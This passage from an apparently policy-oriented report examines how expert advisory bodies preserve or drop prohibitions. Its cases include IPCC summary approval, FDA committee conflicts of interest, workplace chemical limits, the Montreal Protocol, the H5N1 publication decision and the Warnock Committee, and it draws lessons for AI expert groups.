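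Keynyn Brysse, Oppenheimer and two colleagues (2013) looked for a wider pattern by reviewing studies that compared projections with what happened. They found that underestimates were more common than overestimates. For example, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the panel's best estimate had been under 2. The researchers called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it largely to scientists' habits of restraint and scepticism. But they chose which cases to examine, and one of the four had already made the argument in 2007.

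The panel's authors grade findings on fixed scales of confidence and likelihood. Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted these terms throughout the panel's 2013 volume on physical science. The average confidence was "medium", and the average likelihood corresponded to "likely" (a chance above 66%) or "unlikely" (below 33%). The team considered this remarkably conservative for a field whose main conclusion is settled. But a count cannot show that the grades were too low, because medium confidence may be accurate if authors write mostly about questions that are still open.

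Both later studies found much of the caution in the chapters, which governments do not edit line by line, so that caution would remain even if governments had no part in the approval. Scientists who expect hostile readers may soften their wording before any delegate sees it, but the counts cannot distinguish this from ordinary care.

Supporters of line-by-line approval think critics overlook its benefits. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared successive drafts and found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53% in recent assessments. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which consensus failed, as in Berlin. In the one summary they followed from start to finish, most of the changes came before the final session, when authors revised the text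 for clarity and rigour in response to written comments. Field, a co-author, had helped run the process and had some reason to defend it. The finding also doesn't rule out the critics' view, because a summary can lose its most important content even as it gets longer.

The other benefit is ownership, since governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. Martin Parry, who co-chaired the Brussels session, told the delegates that the process was difficult but that "buy-in" by governments was worth it. Some governments have more influence on the wording than others. In the review of the 2007 chapter on danger, the United States wrote 54% of the words that governments submitted. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) also documents unequal participation and the tactics open to co-chairs, authors and delegates.

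### Disputes over the next reports

In 2023, the panel took a week to approve the summary that closed its sixth round of reports. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fossil fuel producers succeeded in weakening the summary's message.

Since then governments have also fought over the timetable. The EU, small island states and many others want the main reports of the seventh round by 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement are due to review their collective progress. China, India and Saudi Arabia are among those that have resisted, and some opponents argue that scientists in developing countries need more time. Delegates failed to agree on dates in Hangzhou in February 2025, which the United States did not attend, and again in Lima that October. Late reports would contain the same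 findings, but would miss the review they were meant to inform.

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the panel. This will remove a government that had often asked for deletions but that, in Berlin, had supported keeping the income groups. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026, the politicisation of climate change had made the panel's approval procedures increasingly difficult.

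### What carries over to AI

As in the talks on autonomous weapons, a few determined governments could remove text that most others wanted, and lack of time helped them. In Brussels the delegates did not reach the last two parts of the summary until after ten at night on the final day. The United States cited the lack of time as one reason to delete a list of especially vulnerable places and systems, and the list was deleted over the objections of at least eight countries. Governments could use the same tactic in an AI group with a fixed deadline and a consensus rule.

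The climate panel is a less useful example of how companies influence expert bodies. Oil firms have no vote in its sessions, so company votes cannot explain what happened to the burning embers diagram. The firms may still have influence through governments. Saudi Arabia owns most of Aramco, one of the world's largest oil producers, so when Saudi delegates object to a sentence about fossil fuels, it is hard to tell whether they are acting for the state or the company. Governments made the UN's scientific panel on AI formally independent of themselves, which prevents companies from influencing it through governments but leaves other routes open.

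A bigger difference is that climate delegates argue over findings, which can be checked against a chapter. When China questioned the data in Brussels, the authors could explain how they had selected 29,000 data series, and the delegates kept the result but changed "more than 90%" to "more than 89%". A proposal to ban facial recognition in public places also relies on evidence, about error rates or the effect on protest, but data cannot settle whether the harm justifies a ban. Members of the EU's expert group who wanted to keep its red lines had no chapter to cite, and when the group dropped the list, no official volume preserved it.

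## How much do industry ties change the advice of scientific committees?

The climate panel provides little evidence about members with industry ties, but committees on medicines and chemicals provide more. These ties can be consulting fees, shares, research grants or jobs. On the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about new drugs, officials read out members' ties at the start of a meeting and members then vote on the record, so researchers can compare members' ties with their votes.

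### Votes on new drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a tie to an affected company. Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The comparison of individual voters uses at most 23 meetings, because it requires a split vote and at least one member with an industry tie.

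*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough to separate members with ties only to the drug's maker from members who also had ties to its competitors.

The first study reports relative risks, which compare the probabilities of a yes vote, and the second reports odds ratios, which compare the odds. The last column of the table puts both on one scale, on the assumption that members without ties vote yes half the time.

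| Member's tie | Votes from | Measured effect | Yes votes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affected company | 2001–04 | Relative risk 1.10 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.17) | 55 |
| A competitor | 2001–04 | Relative risk 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 60 |
| The drug's maker | 2001–04 | Relative risk 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 37, with a plausible range of 20 to 70 |
| The maker only | 1997–2011 | Odds ratio 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60 |
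| The maker and its competitors | 1997–2011 | Odds ratio 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54 |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 1997–2011 | Odds ratio 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83 |

The studies' estimates differ for members tied to the maker, but the earlier estimate is based on only 11 meetings, and its wide interval includes the later result. Most of the effects are modest. The exception is serving on an advisory board, where a member meets the company's staff repeatedly and helps plan the product.

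A tie that modestly changes one member's vote has a smaller effect on the committee's decision. Suppose 13 people vote on a drug, each as likely to say yes as no, so the chance of a majority in favour is 50%. If four of them have ordinary ties and vote yes 55% of the time, that chance rises to about 55%. One member with a seat on the maker's advisory board would instead raise it from 50% to 57.5%, and four such members would raise it to 79%. The ratio that Lurie and colleagues reported describes the vote of the person with the tie, although they wrote that each such person made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug.

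They also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the outcome never changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the agency's supporters took this as proof that its rules on ties were working. The recount is weak evidence for either side. Many votes were unanimously in favour, and removing any three people from a vote of 12 to 0 shrinks the margin, whether or not they were biased. The sample also missed the meeting where ties mattered most. In February 2005 a committee considered three painkillers suspected of causing heart attacks. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among the rest. Without their votes, the committee would have advised taking two of the three drugs off the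 market.

### Did the money change the votes?

A company that wants advice on a new heart drug will tend to ask cardiologists who already think well of it, and those cardiologists might vote for it on a committee even if the company had never paid them. They may also know more about the disease than their colleagues and be right about the drug.

Lurie and colleagues suggest more broadly that a tie of any kind may be a sign that a member is friendly to industry in general, because members with ties to a competitor voted for the drug more often, against what looks like their interest. If so, members with ties to several companies should be the friendliest, but Pham-Kanter found that they voted much like members with no ties. This is evidence against general friendliness, though not decisive, because the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be chance. It also doesn't show whether a single firm influences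 its advisers or just picks the ones who agree with it.

A better test would compare the same member's votes before and after a contract began. Even that would not show that the votes were mistaken, which would require checking whether the drugs supported by members with industry ties turned out worse than others. Neither study set out to do this. RAPS's *Conflicts of interest on FDA's advisory committees* covers a later paper that reached the opposite conclusion from Pham-Kanter's.

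Counting voters' ties also misses other ways that industry can influence a committee. Of the members of the public who spoke at the meetings Lurie's group studied, 37% disclosed a tie, and in 47 cases the drug's maker had paid for the speaker's flight. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the seats that the FDA reserves for the public. Some of the people in those seats are active in organisations that drug companies help to fund, and the agency has paid less attention to their ties than to the scientists' ties.

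The FDA can also overrule its advisers, and a committee free of industry ties would not prevent that. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the agency usually followed the committee's vote, but when it departed from the advice, it was more likely to favour approval than the committee had been.

### Limits on chemicals at work

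A workplace exposure limit is a maximum concentration of a substance in the air. In the United States, a private association called the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has published such limits since the 1940s. Despite its name, it has no formal link to the government. It calls the limits Threshold Limit Values and defines them as levels at which "nearly all workers" can be exposed day after day without harm. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, almost all of the association's 1968 list became legally binding, and many other countries copied its numbers.

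A committee of unpaid volunteers did the work. For each substance, one member gathered the evidence, wrote a justification and proposed a number. The full committee then approved it, at meetings that might cover 20 or 30 substances. Before the 1970s, most of the data on exposed workers was in company files, so the committee kept asking companies for it.

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, traced the sources behind the committee's published justifications for its limits. For 104 of the nearly 600 substances, the committee had relied heavily on unpublished company information, and for 15 of those it had nothing else. Castleman and Ziem used their own judgement to decide what counted as heavy reliance. When they and a state health department asked for the documents, they obtained far fewer than half. Some of the information had never been written down,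 because a company had passed it on by telephone.

From 1970 the committee also had company employees among its working members, officially as nonvoting consultants, and assigned them their own employers' products. In a follow-up based on surviving minutes, Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, counted more than 40 Dow products assigned to a Dow toxicologist and 20 DuPont products assigned to two DuPont employees. Hervey Elkins, a member who retired in 1975, complained that industry representatives often proposed limits far above the levels at which their own plants took action.

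In 1963 the committee set the limit for tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre, mainly because industry representatives said that workers at one manufacturer had come to no apparent harm at that level. Four years later Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert, told the chairman in a confidential letter that he "would not take the risk" of exposing a group of men to that level. Kehoe wanted the limit dropped quietly. The committee instead announced that it might tighten the limit, hoping to provoke the manufacturers into sending data. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee reported, probably by phone, that workers exposed to more than the limit had lead levels in their urine not much above the high end of normal. On the strength of this report, the committee decided over the next two days to raise the limit to 0.10 and to double the limit for a related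 compound.

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the committee's own references. They picked out 158 groups from the studies of people cited in the 1976 justifications, each with a measured exposure and a count of those affected. Among people exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered the effect that the limit was meant to prevent, which ranged from irritated eyes to lung disease. In the 1986 edition the figure was 14%. The limits tracked the concentrations measured in the same studies much more closely than they tracked health effects, and those concentrations accounted for 61% of the variation in the 1986 limits. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mostly written down what industry was already achieving.

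Some of that pattern would appear even without industry influence. Very poisonous substances have both low limits and low exposures, which by itself produces a correlation, and researchers tend to study workplaces where people have fallen ill. The committee also never claimed in its early years to consider health alone, and by 1948 it acknowledged that it balanced health against cost, so members without industry ties might also have picked achievable limits.

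The committee's leaders rejected the criticism. Its chairman in 1988 described the limits as "health-based recommendations" that might fail only some unusually susceptible workers. Herbert Stokinger, who had chaired it in the 1960s, replied that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm at or below a limit. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had cut the limit for benzene from 100 parts per million to 10, and the one for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5. But Elkins, another former chairman, hinted in print at "chicanery" by industry consultants.

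In its next edition the association replaced the references to unpublished company data with published literature, but left most of the limits unchanged. Castleman and Ziem say this concealed the companies' influence instead of removing it. The association has since changed its stated approach. AIHA's *The TLV Journey* (2016) says that the committees no longer consider whether a limit is technically or economically feasible, and ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* tells members to seek consensus, "but not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions".

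Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011), in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*, view the limits more favorably. They credit exposure limits with sparing millions of people serious harm, but concede that some older limits covered chemicals later found to cause cancer. Both sides have interests. Castleman has long testified for plaintiffs in asbestos cases, and Paustenbach ran a consulting firm with industrial clients. They also answer different questions, since a lenient limit can save many lives compared with no limit and still be too high. On whether the limits were too high, the most useful comparison is with the government's research institute for workplace safety, which reviewed the association's 1987 list and judged 98 of the limits too weak.

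### When industry experts helped to end a product

DuPont's employee on the exposure committee also handled CFC-113, a chlorofluorocarbon solvent that electronics firms used to clean circuit boards. Chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer, and within about a decade DuPont and its customers were helping to get rid of CFC-113.

Industry ties do not always lead expert panels to advise weaker limits. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to review that target regularly with the help of expert panels. Engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals held many seats on the technical panels. Yet in 1989 these panels reported that the world could cut the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

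The Montreal Protocol had already settled whether to cut CFCs, so its panels only had to advise on how fast to cut them and what to use instead. An engineer who insisted that nothing could replace CFC-113 would not have saved it, and a rival might have sold the replacement. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a substitute made partly from citrus peel. Companies that used CFCs to make other products had little reason to defend them once a substitute worked. In a 2003 history of the treaty, Edward Parson argues that firms sent good people to the panels partly because those people learned there how to solve the firms' own problems.

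CFC producers had more to lose, but they also made the substitutes. A ban would move customers from a cheap product that anyone could make to newer ones that DuPont and its British rival ICI were racing to develop. DuPont had largely stopped looking for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In early March 1988, its chairman was still telling US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific review found that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

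Those conditions were missing for methyl bromide, which the same treaty covers. Farmers used it to sterilise soil, and many had no substitute that worked as well for the price. Industry experts sat on the methyl bromide panel too. Rich countries agreed to end use of the chemical by 2005 except where users had no feasible alternative, and for that year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Californian strawberry growers kept using it until 2016.

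Industry involvement may also have affected which substitutes were adopted. Many were fluorinated gases that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those back as well.

### A reversal without a product to sell

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the laboratories to publish only their general findings and share the details with experts who needed them. The board reversed itself on 29 and 30 March 2012. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Yoshihiro Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Ron Fouchier's.

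No company stood to gain much from either paper. The board had new material to consider, including revised manuscripts, a classified security briefing and unpublished data about the virus in nature. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu.

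The six dissenters thought the altered virus in Fouchier's paper was as dangerous as the original, which kills many of the people it infects, and that the paper gave enough detail for someone to misuse it soon. They doubted that the surveillance benefits would arrive quickly, since existing systems could not spot such a virus before it spread. They did not object to Kawaoka's paper, which used less virulent strains.

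The board's options had also changed. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February had concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details with selected scientists. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials in effect withdrew the option of partial publication, so members had to choose between full publication and none. We therefore can't tell from the vote how many of the 12 still preferred their December advice.

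One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had designed the agenda and the list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP, the research centre that published the article.) He also alleged a conflict of interest that would not appear in a register of company payments. The experts who addressed the board ran laboratories "involved in this same type of work", according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*, so a restriction would have affected them too. A second dissenter, David Relman, called the concerns legitimate.

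The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board, had also funded the experiments. One of its officials, Amy Patterson, denied that the agenda was slanted and said Osterholm had not commented on the draft when he had the chance (CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012)). New evidence, a missing option and professional sympathy all favoured publication, and we cannot tell from the record how much each mattered.

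The board kept a smaller limit, advising Fouchier to leave out further information that would allow someone to build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. Both papers appeared within three months.

### When a tie matters

The drug studies probably describe a fairly weak form of influence. A committee member with a consulting contract is one of about a dozen voters, FDA staff have examined the company's data independently, and the company's own employees can speak but not vote. On the exposure committee, a company employee's lack of a vote hardly mattered, because the employee could choose the evidence, write the justification and propose the exposure limit, and busy colleagues had little to check the proposal against.

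AI companies are closer to the second position. They hold most of the data on how their systems behave and what safeguards would cost, and their employees have sat on bodies such as the EU's expert group. An odds ratio of 1.49 for people with outside contracts is therefore a poor guide to how an employee would act. An employee's objection also carries more weight under consensus than one vote among 13 would.

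How much a company stands to lose seems to matter more than whether a committee member has ties to it. An engineer whose firm has a substitute ready can be a ban's most useful supporter, as happened with CFC-113. Counting company seats doesn't distinguish that engineer from one whose firm's main product is at stake.

Researchers could test these ideas on the FDA's committees, where they can match each vote to a named person and a declared tie. They cannot do the same for the EU's expert group because its members all signed the same text.

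## Do minority reports help to preserve a limit?

The 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI all signed the same text, but they could have issued a minority report, a signed statement of disagreement that many advisory bodies allow and publish with the main report. If most members want a ban, the few who don't can record their objection there, so the group need not drop the ban to satisfy them. A minority report can also help if only a few members want the ban, because their wording at least stays in print, where a legislator may find it later.

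### Who may dissent, and where

Under the European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), members may annex a summary of their reasons for dissent only if the group fails to reach consensus and they then vote against or abstain. A member who wants to use this right must therefore first refuse to join a consensus. Unless the group votes clause by clause, the member must also vote against the whole report, or abstain on it, to record an objection to one sentence. This may partly explain why nobody in the AI group used the right.

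Detailed minutes would be another way to record disagreement. The European Ombudsman wanted the Commission's standard rules to require minutes that set out the positions members expressed. The Commission's rules call for "meaningful and complete" minutes, which a secretary could write without naming anyone.

Members of the EU's food safety panels have a stronger right. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) lets the panels decide by majority and requires them to record minority opinions. *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2020) requires dissenters to present their opinion no later than the meeting due to adopt the main text. They must give arguments, put their names to the opinion and identify the passage they dispute. The panel must then discuss it, and the minutes record any reply.

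In the EU's medicines committee, what happens when a vote falls short matters as much as the dissent. The European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) requires a text that lacks consensus to win the votes of more than half of all eligible members. With 27 member states and up to five co-opted experts, that means as many as 17 votes. If only 16 of 32 members favour approving a drug, the committee's opinion is negative. The same rule protects a drug already on sale, because 16 votes are not enough to withdraw it.

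| Body | How it adopts a text | Who may dissent | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission expert groups | Consensus in principle, otherwise a simple majority | Members who voted against or abstained | A summary of their reasons in an annex |
| EU food safety panels | Majority of members | Any member, by the adoption meeting | A named, argued opinion inside the main one |
| EU medicines committee | Consensus if possible, otherwise more than half of eligible members | Any member, including those from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, who have no vote | Names in the opinion and written reasons appended to it |
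| UK scientific advisory committees | Consensus as the aim | Any member | Both positions, with names only if the holders ask |
| A US health commission | Vote | Voting members only | One page in an appendix, however many people sign it |

The last row comes from the commission's *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*. One page is enough to state an objection but hardly enough to draft and defend an alternative ban.

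British advisers can record a disagreement more easily than they can argue for it afterwards. The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) warns committees not to overlook different views in pursuit of unanimity. But once a committee has reported its position, or its majority and minority positions, members "should support that decision". They may speak to journalists in a personal capacity, but not about the committee's outputs.

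The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, require every author to approve a report's final draft. Their review guidelines do not mention dissent, but their committees have sometimes published it. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Minority Statement* (1992), members of a panel on research misconduct refused to support the panel's report, partly because they found it "equivocal in defining misconduct". Such a statement may be the only public evidence of an argument over a prohibition because, under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, drafts stay confidential even after the report is published.

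### The Warnock Committee

In July 1982 the British government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policies on fertility treatment and embryo research. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was then four years old. The members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian, and Anne McLaren, a specialist in embryo development. None of them worked for a company with a stake in the result.

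The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) says that people generally want "some barriers that are not to be crossed". It recommended a red line in the strict sense, making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time in a freezer. Scientists would need a licence from a new public authority for research within the 14 days.

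The members conceded that there was no single biological stage at which research had to stop, but they wanted a precise rule to calm public anxiety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. The British Medical Association preferred 14 days. Other groups wanted research to stop when the embryo starts attaching to the womb, at about six days, or when it finishes, at 11 to 13 days. A limit based only on the embryo's capacity for pain would have allowed research for about three weeks or more.

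Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the decision to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The members chose the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15, as their reference point. It is the last stage at which an embryo can form identical twins, so they took it as the beginning of an individual's development and set the limit just before it. Counting in days also made the rule easy to check, because an inspector needs only the date of fertilisation.

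Half the members signed at least one of three dissents.

| Subject | Signatories | What they wanted | What Parliament enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | 3 | No research on embryos at all | Research under licence for up to 14 days |
| Embryos made for research | 4 | Research only on embryos left over from fertility treatment | Permission to make embryos for research, under licence |
| Surrogacy | 2 | Licensed non-profit agencies; the majority wanted to ban all agencies | A ban on commercial agencies only |

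All seven members who dissented on embryo research wanted stricter limits, and nobody signed a statement asking for a limit longer than 14 days. The committee split nine to seven on whether scientists should be allowed to make embryos purely for research, but its members agreed that Parliament, not the licensing authority, should decide.

The three who opposed all embryo research thought it wrong to destroy something that could become a person, whatever the benefit. They compared IVF with heart transplants, which surgeons had improved without ever intending a patient to die. They also predicted that if Parliament allowed any research, limits on its "time and type" would erode, and doctors would create more embryos than a patient needed so that some were left over.

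The four who objected only to making embryos for research needed one sentence to dissent, because the main report already set out their reasons next to the majority's. Footnotes in the relevant chapter named the dissenters, but the list of recommendations at the back, where a busy reader is likely to look, gave the majority's position without the footnotes. In a House of Commons debate that November (Hansard, 1984), one speaker cited research on embryos "created for a specific purpose" as the committee's conclusion, without mentioning how narrowly it had divided.

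Parliament nearly imposed a stricter limit than the majority wanted. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have stopped almost all embryo research, much as the three dissenters had proposed. Opponents used up the available time, so it never became law. The government's bill, introduced in 1989, contained two alternative clauses, one banning research and the other allowing it on embryos up to 14 days old. MPs chose the second by 364 to 193 in April 1990. Under the resulting Act, a scientist who keeps an embryo longer can go to prison for up to ten years.

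The strictest dissent reached Parliament as a complete alternative to the committee's plan. The same proposal might well have reached Parliament without the committee, since churches and anti-abortion groups were also campaigning for it.

Parliament came closer to the dissenters on surrogacy, who had asked for a weaker ban, than to the majority. In 1985 it outlawed commercial agencies, a step both sides had supported. Legislators can see from a published dissent which part of a proposal everyone supports, and if they are in a hurry they may enact only that part.

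### Dissent or statute?

The 14-day limit restricted researchers very little for most of its history. According to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, the committee never expected that it would take scientists more than 30 years to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for 13 days. Two teams did so in 2016, and before then neither the dissents nor the law had been tested much.

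Laboratories in many countries follow the voluntary guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. In 2021 the society took research on human embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited activities. It called for public discussion and said specialist reviewers could consider individual projects where the public and local law supported such research. The society replaced a red line with a balancing test only five years after the limit began to constrain research.

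In Britain the same experiment remained a crime. The law the committee recommended was still in force, with amendments, when the legal scholar Emma Cave reviewed its history in 2022. The British regulator backed extending the limit to 28 days in late 2024, but only Parliament can extend it.

This comparison suggests that the statute did more than the dissents to keep the limit in place. Anyone revising the society's guidelines could also have read the Warnock dissents, but could change the rule without a vote in Parliament. Differing interests may also explain part of the difference, since many of the society's members are researchers who would gain from a longer limit and most MPs would not.

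The dissents could still have helped indirectly, by deterring scientists from reopening the question. A scientist who asks Parliament for 28 days gives opponents a chance to ask for a ban, and the committee's near-tie and the 1985 vote showed how many might support one. But the deterrent comes from the number of opponents, and printing their reasons adds only a little to it.

The three dissenters' prediction was half right. In 2001 Parliament widened the purposes for which scientists may use embryos to include research into serious disease, and in 2008 it allowed embryos that combine human and animal material. It kept the 14-day limit both times. A list of permitted purposes is easier to extend gradually than a number, because each addition can look like a small step. In Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, Warnock said the limit was one of the committee's two best achievements.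 After laboratories came close to the limit, she still thought it was too soon to extend it.

### Dissent in Germany and Norway

The German parliament's inquiry commission on AI, which sat from 2018 to 2020, had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. The experts included employees of IBM and the digital industry association Bitkom, along with academics and trade unionists. The governing parties held most of the parliamentary seats. The opposition could be outvoted, but the commission printed dissenting opinions in its final report.

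Unlike a dissenting expert, a dissenting political party may soon be in power. The Greens and the Free Democrats were in opposition while the commission sat, but they joined the government in December 2021. Their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats rejected both biometric surveillance in public places and lethal autonomous weapons outside human control. This is weak evidence for the value of dissent, because the Social Democrats had belonged to the commission's majority and all three parties had fought an election in the meantime.

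Norway is a better place to look for a general pattern. Its government publishes the reports of its advisory commissions in a numbered series, and the reports usually name the members who disagree with a recommendation. *Expertisation or Greater Representation?*, by Johan Christensen and Stine Hesstvedt (2019), traces who sat on these commissions between 1972 and 2016 and finds that academics became more prominent. A trade union's representative may dissent because the union expects it, while a professor may dissent over a point of method. Only the representative's dissent resembles a company objecting to a ban, so any count of dissents has to consider who the members were.

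Counting dissents would not be enough to show whether they affect what becomes law, because controversial recommendations attract more dissent and are also less likely to be enacted. Recommendations with dissents would therefore fail more often even if the dissents had no effect. A fair test would compare proposals that were equally controversial beforehand, some with a published dissent and some without.

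### Footnotes, articles and resignations

Members who do not write a minority report can object in other ways. The EU's expert group dealt with its dispute over long-term risks in a footnote, and Metzinger, one of its members, used a newspaper article to criticise the missing red lines. Advisers to Axon objected by resigning.

A footnote has the advantage of appearing in the official text, but the majority has to accept its wording, whereas dissenters choose the wording of a minority report themselves.

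A member who writes a newspaper article instead has the same freedom and will probably reach more readers that week. But an official who opens the guidelines five years later will not find the article there, and the article does not show how many other members agreed. Some advisers cannot write one. EFSA, for example, treats the views that members express in its panels' deliberations as confidential, except for minority opinions.

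Resigning puts more pressure on a sponsor than any printed objection, as Axon found when it paused its Taser drones. But members who resign lose their influence over later decisions. A minority report lets members object to one recommendation and stay for the next. The three strictest members of the Warnock Committee signed the main report, with a reservation about embryo research.

### Does dissent make advice weaker?

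The usual objection to minority reports is that a divided report carries less authority, and there is some evidence for this. In a survey experiment, *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental regulation. A company that opposes a ban could publish a dissent and tell legislators that the experts disagree.

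Disagreement over values may do less damage than disagreement over facts. Warnock told ministers that unity on such sensitive issues would have been surprising, and that the committee's divisions reflected those in society. Parliament still enacted the 14-day limit six years later. Readers may doubt a measurement when they learn that experts dispute it, but most people already know that others disagree with them about embryos or police cameras.

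The other objection is that an easy right to dissent gives members less reason to compromise. How much this matters depends on what members could do without that right. In the earlier example of 52 members who each have a 2% chance of objecting, strict consensus would remove a clause about 65% of the time. For a ban with broad support, it would be better to vote and print objections, because the group would almost always keep the clause, though about 65% of the time it would publish at least one dissent beside it.

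A minority report can weaken a ban that only a minority wants. On the number line used earlier, where 0 is no ban and 10 is a complete one, a campaigner who wants 8 might bargain a reluctant company up to 4. If the campaigner gives up bargaining and writes a dissent in favour of 8 instead, the others may settle on 2. The stricter wording then appears in an appendix, but the recommendation that legislators are most likely to follow is weaker than the one the campaigner could have negotiated.

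## Which procedures preserve limits?

A minority report preserves the wording of a ban, but usually in an appendix. To keep the ban in the recommendation itself, a group needs other procedures, most of which it has to choose before debate begins. No controlled experiment has tested these procedures on AI red lines, so the evidence comes from comparing cases that also differ in other ways.

### A mandate to name forbidden uses

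An authority can instruct a group to list the uses of AI that the law should forbid, or to explain in writing why it found none. The group then cannot meet its mandate with principles alone, and a member who wants no bans has to argue openly for an empty list.

Expert bodies seem more likely to recommend limits when their mandate asks for policy advice. The best evidence is the EU's expert group, which recommended a ban only once it was asked to advise lawmakers, although public criticism may also have influenced it. The UN's scientific panel on AI is also consistent with this, since its mandate rules out prescriptions and it has made none.

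The main risk is that members fill the list of red lines with uses that none of them sells, or with a category as general as the German Data Ethics Commission's "untenable" harm. An authority can prevent this by asking members whether to ban particular uses, such as live facial recognition in public places. But officials would then choose which bans the experts consider.

### Seats and conflicts of interest

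A cap limits the share of seats industry can hold, while an exclusion rule keeps anyone with a stake in the outcome out of the decision. As a compromise, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency lets scientists with a relevant conflict of interest attend the panels that classify substances as causes of cancer. These "invited specialists" share what they know but take no part in the classification. An AI group could hear from company engineers in the same way.

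The drug committees in the United States provide fairly good evidence that some ties to companies are associated with votes that favor companies. There is much weaker evidence that removing members with ties leads to stricter limits. The European Group on Ethics had no company members and proposed no bans, while engineers from industry helped speed up the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. The workplace exposure committee shows that taking away a company employee's vote achieves little if the employee still writes the draft.

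Capping the number of members with industry ties does almost nothing on its own under consensus, because a single objector can block a red line. Excluding all such members would also lose expertise, particularly in AI, where many of the people who understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for grants and computing power.

### A vote when consensus fails

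In a hypothetical group of 52 members, 26 come from industry. They oppose a proposed ban as a bloc, and everyone else supports it. The ban fails under consensus. It fails again if the group then falls back on a simple majority, because it needs 27 votes and the vote ties at 26 to 26. If one industry member switched sides, the ban would pass by 27 to 25.

An industry member could switch sides. The EU's expert group had the same numbers, and Klöver and Fanta reported that a company employee, Urs Bergmann, co-led its work on red lines. His role doesn't show how he would have voted on a final text. But if each of the 26 industry members had an independent 5% chance of switching sides, and none of the other members switched, there would be about a 74% chance of at least one industry member doing so.

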